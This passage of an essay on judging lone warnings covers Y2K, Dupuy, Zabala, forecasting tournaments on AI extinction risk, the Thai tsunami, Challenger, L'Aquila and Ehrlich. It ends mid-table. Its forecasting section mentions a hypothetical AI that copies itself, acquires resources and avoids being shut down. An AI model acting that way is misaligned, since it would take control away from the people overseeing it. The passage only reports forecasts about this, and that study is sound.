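In places that had made repairs, the quiet New Year is weak evidence that the danger was not serious. Suppose somebody thinks the danger was as likely to be serious as not, and that repairs would have prevented serious failures 95 per cent of the time. A quiet New Year then lowers the probability that the danger was serious only from 50 to 49 per cent. In a place that had repaired nothing, where a serious danger would have caused such failures 80 per cent of the time, it lowers the probability to 17 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether Italy and South Korea had really gone without repairs.

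Both sides may be partly right. The faults that programmers corrected show that the problem existed, but they do not show whether leaving them would have brought down power grids or only produced a few months of wrong bills. What the repairers found is better evidence of whether a heeded warning was justified than the calm that followed.

### Treating the disaster as fated

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that people often have all the evidence they need about a coming disaster and still do nothing, because they do not believe what they know. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, roughly "For an enlightened doomsaying"), he cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a great war had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that once it broke out, it quickly seemed ordinary. Dupuy thinks that a disaster people see as one possibility among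 several does not become real to them until it happens.

He therefore proposes that people treat the disaster as fated and look back from it to the present, so that they are moved to prevent it. He likes to retell the philosopher Günther Anders's version of the story of Noah. Tired of warning people who take no notice, Noah dresses in mourning. When a crowd asks who has died, he answers that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that Noah's words may turn out false.

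If people prevent a disaster, it was not fated. Dupuy recognizes this problem and answers that the picture of the future must keep a small element of uncertainty. His model is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks works because accidental war always remains possible, like a fate that leaders can only keep postponing. But this brings back the uncertainty that supposedly makes disasters seem unreal to people. A villager who hears that the slide is certain may also decide that draining the rock is pointless.

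If Nuñez followed Dupuy's proposal, he would have to say that the cliff will certainly fall whenever he thought a slide was a serious possibility. The villagers could not tell from his warnings whether the chance was 5 per cent or 95, and one quiet week would badly damage his credibility. An audience also cannot treat every possible disaster as fated, so it still needs to know which ones are likely before it decides which to picture that way.

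His diagnosis fits the many people who accept the evidence on climate change, or the flood map of their own street, and still live as if nothing would happen. It fits the villagers less well, because they have only a stranger's word that the rock has cracked and so do not know about the danger.

### Predictions and warnings

In *Signs from the Future* (2025), the philosopher Santiago Zabala argues that someone who makes a prediction asks people to submit to what is coming, whereas someone who gives a warning presses them to change the present. In his example, telling people that a virus has spread leaves them nothing to do about it, but telling them that it will spread unless they act invites them to stop it. He concludes that whether a warning comes true matters less than the pressure it puts on people.

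This is why it is unfair to mock Jonah because Nineveh survived. God used his announcement to change how people lived, and it succeeded. Zabala also thinks that audiences often fail to respond even when the evidence is clear, so repeating it will not help. In an interview for the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he says that activists, artists and journalists often warn more effectively than scientists. His example is Banksy's painting of British members of parliament as chimpanzees, which he thinks is more powerful than a truthful newspaper editorial.

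People do not generally have to submit to a prediction; somebody who hears a forecast of rain can take an umbrella. A warning includes a prediction that harm will or may follow if nobody acts. If the cliff would have held anyway, the villagers who left their fields because of Nuñez's warning gave up a week's work for nothing. They can forgive him for a warning that did not come true only if they have some reason to think that harm would have followed if they had not acted, or that the risk was high enough to justify leaving.

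A crank can also exert pressure as well as anyone. Zabala acknowledges that if truth is not enough to make people listen, they must decide whose warning to heed. He recommends learning to listen and interpret. This is good advice for people who ignore warnings they have reason to believe, but it would not help the villagers choose between Nuñez and a more eloquent man who wanted them to climb up beside the cliff to escape a flood.

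## Attempts to persuade forecasters about human extinction

Researchers have given an audience nearly everything it needs to judge a warning about human extinction well, including pay, written arguments and months of discussion. Many in the audience were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

The warning came from groups of experts who had colleagues, credentials and a published literature, so they were much better placed than Nuñez. Their results show how far argument persuades good reasoners who have no past case for comparison, but they can't show how people treat a lone observer.

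### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict accurately, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote about it with the institute, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers next combined the two groups into mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning and could revise its own. The participants exchanged millions of words, according to *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023).

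Rewarding accuracy was difficult because forecasts about 2100 would take too long to check, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts, and those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately got the highest scores. The organizers also paid bonuses for persuasive written explanations.

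In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
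| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. To raise an estimate from 0.38 to 3 per cent, a superforecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 8, far less than the 90 that made Nuñez a good witness. But the superforecasters may already have given the experts' views some weight. Warnings about AI were public long before 2022, and people who have already allowed for an argument should not change their estimate again when they hear it repeated.

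In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are unlikely ever to be embarrassed by being wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

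The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come after 2050 would make similar forecasts. The overestimates may come from the curse of knowledge, which Camerer and colleagues found among business students, rather than from a wish to be proved right.

The tournament also had practical problems. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant wrote that feedback on his notes often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the subject. He added that his team seemed like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

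The experts were not a random sample of people who know about these dangers. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about human extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Some may have become experts because they were already worried.

Forecasts of very small probabilities may also depend on the question's wording. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But nobody had tested that, and a much smaller effect could still explain an eightfold gap.

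The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Hadshar reports that when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI. A superforecaster can consider extinction unlikely but still likely enough to justify precautions.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some critics thought the superforecasters had simply not heard the case for worrying about AI from people who could make it well. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

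The organizers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom the organizers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

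The sceptics read a series of essays on the danger and questioned experts from the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
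|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Average of the concerned participants | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their average fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Five raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs. To move from their own median of 0.12 per cent to the concerned group's final median of 20 per cent, they would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

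Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics were responsible for little of this change. Three of the six said they thought disaster less likely because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. Anyone giving a self-defeating warning, which makes disaster less likely if people heed it, ought to lower their forecast when people start to do so.

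### What the two sides disagreed about

To test whether the two sides misunderstood each other, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did, saying that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, that it is hard to kill everybody, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The sceptics also summarized the concerned group's case fairly well.

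A reader noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary left out an important argument, the concerned group's view that *survival* would require many things to go right.

This omission matters because an outcome looks unlikely when it depends on a long list of conditions. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 30 per cent chance, its probability is 0.3^5, or about 0.2 per cent. But if survival requires five independent things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. People can therefore agree that the future holds many steps and still disagree enormously about what will happen if nobody does anything special.

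Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone may be able to summarize an argument without fully understanding it. Still, after 80 hours, inattention no longer seems a good explanation.

The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case their views would soon converge as events unfolded. The participants and organizers thought of about 250 questions that might settle part of the dispute, and everyone made forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each question, participants said how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were.

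One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether, by 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar organization would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, weighting yes and no by how likely the participants thought each was. The pair began 22.7 percentage points apart and would, on average, end about 21.5 points apart, closing only about 5 per cent of the gap.

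Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent therefore cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will later raise their estimate to 1 per cent or above, since a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent estimate already adds 0.1 per cent to the average.

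The sceptics generally said that a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would affect them much more than theory, but they thought such a demonstration unlikely. The figure of 5 per cent therefore does not mean that nothing could persuade them. The concerned participants would worry less if years passed without such a demonstration. The project asked about each question separately, so it could not measure the combined effect of several surprises.

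The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

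Much, but not all, of the dispute was therefore about timing. The median estimates were still 1 per cent and 32 per cent for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people within some five-year period before 2100.

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after people reached their continents. Both groups were generalizing from the past, but they considered different events relevant. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, an attitude close to epistemic learned helplessness.

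A commenter on the institute's summary thought this distrust was justified, and that an argument which fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That depends on whether a sound argument would have persuaded them. Suppose the sceptics would be unpersuaded by 95 per cent of sound arguments of this kind and 99 per cent of unsound ones. Their scepticism would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.96, which is almost no evidence against the argument. If they would have accepted half of the sound ones, the ratio would be about 0.5, and their scepticism would be much stronger evidence against it.

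Another commenter suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with the past. People who expect a first disaster have to explain why it will happen, because they can't point to the record as people who expect no change can. This is true, but needing a long argument does not make the argument more reliable.

Adversarial collaborations seem to change more minds when the participants can run an experiment, which nobody can do on human extinction. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects described some change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. One scholar said that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held.

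### Checking the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, none of them about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the participants' predictions.

Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. Their forecasts included language models' scores on three standard tests and the year an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

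| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four results was about 2 to 4 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, but that would be the correct combined ratio only if the results were independent. All four depended on how fast AI was improving, so together they are much weaker evidence in the experts' favour than that figure suggests.

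The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air also captured far less than either group predicted, and the experts' forecast was again further off. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but the faster change came only in AI.

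Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

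The "no change" rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Like the rock on the volcanic island, it can never predict the first disaster of any kind, so a good score on such questions does not show an ability to predict one.

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about dangers by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. More accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so scores on these questions do not help an audience choose between the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

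This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates because of their records. Those records came mainly from questions that resolved within two years, and someone can be good at those without being good at judging something that has never happened. A good record may still be useful for judging long-range forecasts, since 38 questions over three years may be too few to separate skill from luck, and nobody will know until much later who was right about 2100.

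A forecaster's record on closely related questions may be more useful, since the experts did better on AI questions. But predicting that AI will improve quickly is different from predicting that it will kill everyone. Similarly, if Nuñez correctly predicted which small stones would fall this week, the villagers should take his eyesight more seriously, but he could still be wrong about what the crack will do.

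Before these results, reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, had seemed to favour the lower estimates. Among the top-scoring fifth of experts, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among experts overall. But that top fifth contained only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored well mainly because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because many had discussed forecasting together for years.

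### A talk at Harvard

A less expert audience changed its views more readily in 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk that March. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why he thinks advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

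About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
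|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had begun with similar estimates, so the less informed people were not simply catching up with the others. One explanation is that the arguments were new to the less informed people, and new evidence should move people more than evidence they have already considered. Another is that they knew too little to notice weaknesses in the arguments. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the fall in the experts' estimates came from just two people.

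The study has other limits. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and began with a median estimate of about 50 per cent. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent on a similar question, though that question did not assume unimpeded development. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. The speaker, who was trying to persuade them, was also one of the study's two authors.

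Answers rose by about six points on average, which is a better measure of the change than the rise in the median from 50 to 70 per cent. Respondents could choose only among seven ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next.

The Harvard audience's rise is closer to the sceptics' small change when measured in odds than in percentage points. Going from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.3, while the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, which multiplies them by 1.2. The first change is hundreds of times larger in percentage points, but people near 50 per cent can move several points on evidence that would barely change a forecast near zero. The Harvard audience may have been easier to move mainly because it started near 50 per cent.

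Counterarguments can reverse the effect of a warning. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a survey of about 570 people who read arguments for worrying about AI. When the arguments came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimates of the danger more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise them. The estimates also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons.

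*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI argued against conspiracy theories, concludes that many believers are much more responsive to evidence than psychologists have tended to assume. But a conspiracy either happened or did not, and may have left documents and witnesses. Someone warning of human extinction can offer only indirect evidence, and listeners must judge what it implies about an event that has never occurred.

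## Telling true lone warnings from false ones

People who think a lone warning should be heard often cite earlier ones that came true. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy collected such cases in their book *Warnings* (2017). In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says the book began when he noticed how often investigators find, after a disaster, that an expert had foreseen it. Even if that happens nearly every time, it does not show that people should listen to more warnings.

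### The selection problem

A possible disaster may or may not happen, and somebody may or may not warn of it. Suppose a country faces 1,000 possible disasters, and 20 of them happen.

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 18 | 490 |
| Nobody warned | 2 | 490 |

Suppose a country faces 1,000 possible disasters, of which 20 happen. An investigator who studies those 20 will find that somebody warned of 18 of them, or 90 per cent. But people also warn of 490 of the 980 disasters that never happen, a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent. An official who listens to every warning will therefore hear 508, of which only 18, about 3.5 per cent, will come true. A warning is weak evidence here because its likelihood ratio is only 1.8 (90 per cent divided by 50 per cent), which raises the chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

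Stories of ignored prophets all come from the top left cell, where a disaster followed the warning. If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning is counted in the top right cell with the predictions of cranks. This may have happened to some of the warnings about the year 2000 problem. Nobody holds an inquiry into a disaster that did not happen, so the 490 false warnings are easy to forget.

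In *What makes a good prophecy?*, Harford (2024) describes being asked at a conference for a forecast as good as the previous keynote speaker's. That speaker, a scientist, had warned in the autumn of 2019 of a deadly pandemic. Harford advises against being too awestruck that the warning came true, because conference audiences hear many such warnings. If a different disaster had struck in 2020, they would now be praising a different speaker.

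### Hindsight

Knowing how things turned out also makes an ignored warning look better than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments on this with students in Israel. In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students also read a final sentence saying how the event had ended. Different groups read different endings, so most endings were false.

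In one group, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, roughly what evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would produce.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. For example, the British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, after a landslide, a crack that had looked like many others may seem like an obvious warning sign.

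In the second experiment, 80 students knew an outcome but had to answer as if they did not. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who really did not know. In the third, 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and learning the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Anyone who judges officials after a disaster must likewise guess how things looked to people who did not know the outcome, and is likely to think the officials had clearer signs than they did.

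Some change of opinion after an event is reasonable, because the event itself is evidence that it was likely. Fischhoff accepts this, but his students also thought they would have known beforehand that it was likely. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat his experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The evidence for hindsight bias extends well beyond these attempts, with more than 800 papers on the subject.

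The average effect of hindsight bias was also moderate. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a danger that deserved a probability of 8 per cent beforehand would seem afterwards to have deserved 15 per cent. A bias of that size can make an audience seem more foolish than it was, but it can't make a worthless warning look obviously good.

### A tsunami in Thailand

In the summer of 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, a former head of Thailand's weather service, announced that a tsunami was "going to occur for sure". *His Warning Ignored, Thai Meteorologist Now Plays Key Role* (Barta, 2005) reports that Smith was an electrical engineer who had largely taught himself about earthquakes. Every Pacific tsunami he had studied began with an earthquake of at least magnitude 7.4. Such earthquakes were almost unknown near Thailand, but he believed that pressure along the region's faults made one inevitable, and that the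 resort island of Phuket lay in the tsunami's path. He went public after a tsunami killed more than 1,000 people in Papua New Guinea.

Officials could check the earthquake records, which seemed to contradict him. *Medieval forewarning of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami in Thailand* (Jankaew, Atwater and colleagues, 2008) reports that the regional catalogue for the previous two centuries listed no earthquake above magnitude 7.9. Few scientists expected a deadly tsunami in Thailand, partly because they thought the island of Sumatra would shield it. IRIS's *2004 Sumatra* adds that some faults like the one off Sumatra had seemed unable to produce an earthquake above magnitude 8.5. On 26 December 2004 the Sumatra fault produced one of magnitude 9.1. The tsunami killed more than 220,000 people in 14 countries, including more than 5,000 in Thailand.

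Smith was less alone than he appeared. Yeates reports that the geologist Ron Harris published a paper in 1997 showing that the risk along the Sumatra fault was building, and that he warned the Indonesian government. *The Boxing Day 2004 tsunami* (Cummins and Leonard, 2005) notes that by September 2004 an Australian government newsletter had described how an earthquake there could send a tsunami across the whole Indian Ocean. Someone looking for other experts in 1998 could have found at least one whose own research had led him to a similar conclusion.

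People on the coast acted on Smith's warning at first. Villagers ran into the hills, causing traffic accidents, and tourists checked out of their hotels. Phuket's governor at the time says that more than 10,000 visitors cancelled their trips. Officials then sent out trucks with loudspeakers to reassure people, and warned Smith not to come to the island. They could see the harm his warning was doing, and he could not tell them when the wave would come.

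Someone who weighed Smith's warning fairly would have stayed on the beach but wanted a warning system. Jankaew and colleagues later found layers of sand suggesting that the previous tsunami of this size had struck the Thai coast about 550 to 700 years ago. If one comes every 600 years, the chance of one in the six and a half years after Smith's announcement was only about 1 per cent.

But a small yearly risk can justify a permanent precaution. VOA's *Thai Meteorologist Returns to Oversee Tsunami Warning System* puts the cost of a regional system at $30 million and quotes Smith's estimate that an alert could have saved perhaps 60,000 people in countries the wave reached later. At one such wave every 600 years, the system would save an average of 100 lives a year. An official who gave Smith a one-in-ten chance of being right should still have expected it to save ten lives a year. Nobody had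 these figures in 1998, but officials could have asked for rough estimates instead of calling him mad.

The backlash may also have led to deaths. According to Fox News, Smith said the forecasters on duty in 2004 knew what was coming but feared blame for a false alarm. The weather service said it knew about an hour beforehand that a tsunami was possible. It hesitated because it could not tell how big the wave would be, and because a warning might harm tourism and anger the government.

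Smith had foreseen the tsunami, but that did not make his later warnings reliable. *Thai climate experts warn of major storm in coming months* (Sanyal, 2008) reports that he thought Bangkok might have its worst storm in 50 years within months. The storm never came. This is weak evidence against him, because the scientists had admitted that such a storm was unlikely, but few people retell the story of this failed warning.

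### The *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Roger Boisjoly, one of the most insistent, believed that cold made the rubber O-rings between sections of each booster too stiff to seal the joints in time. After the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), he had found soot where hot gas had blown past a seal. In July 1985 he had warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could mean "a catastrophe of the highest order". The engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) for the *Challenger* launch.

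Boisjoly was hardly alone, since other engineers agreed with him and his company at first supported them. His listeners were mostly engineers, who could read his charts and had seen damaged rings themselves. But NASA's managers found the evidence inconclusive because gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol's managers then reversed the company's advice, overruling the engineers who had asked for a delay (Hidden Brain, *The Cassandra Curse*). The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

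The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the managers had erred by comparing the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. Rings were damaged on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage.

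A fair hearer could have heeded Boisjoly without being sure he was right, because waiting for warmer weather would have done far less harm than losing seven lives and a shuttle. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley calculated in 1989 that the flight records implied at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. The 24 earlier launches without a disaster gave little reassurance, because they could rule out only a failure rate above about 12 per cent and none had taken place in such cold.

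Hindsight probably makes the managers' doubts look sillier than they were. The engineers had not shown them the comparison with undamaged flights, and staff at NASA and Thiokol had accepted damaged rings before. The managers could reasonably say that nobody had proved the danger, but they were wrong to require proof before they would delay.

### Radon before an earthquake

Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a physics laboratory in central Italy, had built detectors for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. He believed that a rise in radon meant an earthquake was coming. At the end of March 2009, after months of small tremors around the city of L'Aquila, he warned of an imminent earthquake in Sulmona, a town more than 50 kilometres away. Nothing happened there, and the authorities reported him for spreading alarm. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck L'Aquila and killed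 about 300 people.

Giuliani's public warning had named the wrong town and the wrong day, though many newspapers then described him as a prophet whom nobody had believed. A mayor who trusted the warning might have sent people from Sulmona to L'Aquila. Giuliani said afterwards that he had seen radon rise again on the night of the main earthquake but had not dared to announce it. An international commission of earthquake scientists set up by the Italian government found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of that earthquake.

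Unlike the audience, seismologists could interpret his readings. They had studied radon for decades without finding that it predicted earthquakes reliably, and they could also consider his false alarm at Sulmona.

A disaster can follow a warning by luck. Suppose ten amateurs each choose one day in ten at random and predict an earthquake for that day. When an earthquake comes, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them predicted it. Giuliani's case therefore belongs in the top left cell only if a warning counts as true whenever some disaster happens near the predicted place and time.

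Giampaolo Giuliani's radon readings before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake deserved little or no weight, but dismissing them was no reason to feel safe. A run of small tremors makes a large earthquake more likely, though the chance of one on any given day probably stayed below 1 per cent. People in L'Aquila had a custom of sleeping outdoors after a strong tremor, which meant only a cold night. Shortly before the earthquake, an official said on television that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. Relatives of the dead said that such reassurances had persuaded people to stay indoors.

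In October 2012 a court sentenced that official and six scientists to six years in prison. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (2016) treats the verdict as an example of hindsight bias because the court thought the experts should have known more than they could have. Hindsight may well have influenced the court, but the prosecutors' main complaint was that the experts had wrongly reassured people, and someone could have made that complaint even if no earthquake had followed. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and shortened the official's sentence.

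### A famine that did not come

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. India had recently needed enormous shipments of American grain after two failed monsoons.

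Terrible famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other places in the 1970s, but they killed perhaps a few million people. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertilizer and irrigation, had raised harvests faster than the population grew. India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

Ehrlich was even less of a lone observer than Boisjoly. Other writers had made similar forecasts, his book was a bestseller, and he explained it to millions on television. Famine was familiar, and only the scale he predicted was new. People could check most of his evidence, since governments published population and harvest figures. They could also ask plant breeders about the new crop varieties, which farmers were already sowing in 1968.

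A fair listener should have accepted Ehrlich's population figures and thought large famines quite possible, but doubted that they were inevitable. That would have been a good reason to fund crop research and family planning. Acting on the forecast exactly as he gave it could have been disastrous, because he supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries it classed as past saving, including India.

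If Ehrlich's warning frightened governments into preventing the famine, as some of his defenders say, his forecast was still wrong, because he had said that the famine would come in spite of any emergency programme. A forecast of famine *unless* governments acted might have been right. His warning may have had some effect on governments, although breeders had been working on the new wheat since the 1940s.

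### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and Eddy wanted a way to recognize warnings like Boisjoly's before the disaster. Their "Cassandra coefficient" is a list of 24 signs in four groups. According to IBM, the user scores each sign as high, medium, low or absent.

| Group | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| The warning | Some response is available; nothing like it has happened before; experts wrongly agree that it won't; it is too big to take in; it sounds outlandish; it is in plain sight but people overlook it |
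| The decision makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; they have other plans; they do not understand the subject; they dislike the remedy for ideological reasons; they lack courage; they settle for half-measures; they fail to notice what is unusual |
| The warner | Proven expertise; reliance on data; an unusual way of thinking; a habit of questioning accepted views; a sense of personal responsibility; anxiety; an off-putting manner |
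| The critics | They demand more proof than anyone can get in time; they have a personal or professional stake; they reject the warning without being experts; they say it can wait |

Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. He describes a genuine Cassandra as a recognized expert who has typically never predicted a disaster before and who often runs the programme that collects the data. He also asks whether critics find fault with the data or just dismiss the conclusion. According to MIT News, he has also observed that such people ask other experts to prove them wrong. These signs overlap with Goldman's evidence for judging experts.

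However, the list mixes up whether people will ignore a warning with whether the warning is true. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017), a review of the book, describes the coefficient as a measure of the risk that decision makers will ignore a warning. Clarke says it can also help to tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little". Busy officials and an outlandish subject help to explain why people ignore a warning, but people would ignore a false warning for the same reasons.

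Hidden Brain describes a warning that people heeded. In 2003 Andrew Natsios, head of the American aid agency USAID, persuaded President George W. Bush to respond to the killings in Darfur, in western Sudan. Having campaigned for Bush helped Natsios get a hearing, but only his satellite photographs of burning villages were evidence that he was right.

Scoring Smith's warning and Ehrlich's on what people knew at the time shows how little the list may separate true warnings from false ones. A reasonable scorer might give these answers:

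| Group | Smith in 1998 | Ehrlich in 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | High: no precedent in living memory, but sirens could help | High: a famine of unheard-of size, but crop research and birth control could help |
| The decision makers | High: local officials were protecting tourism | High: responsibility lay with dozens of governments |
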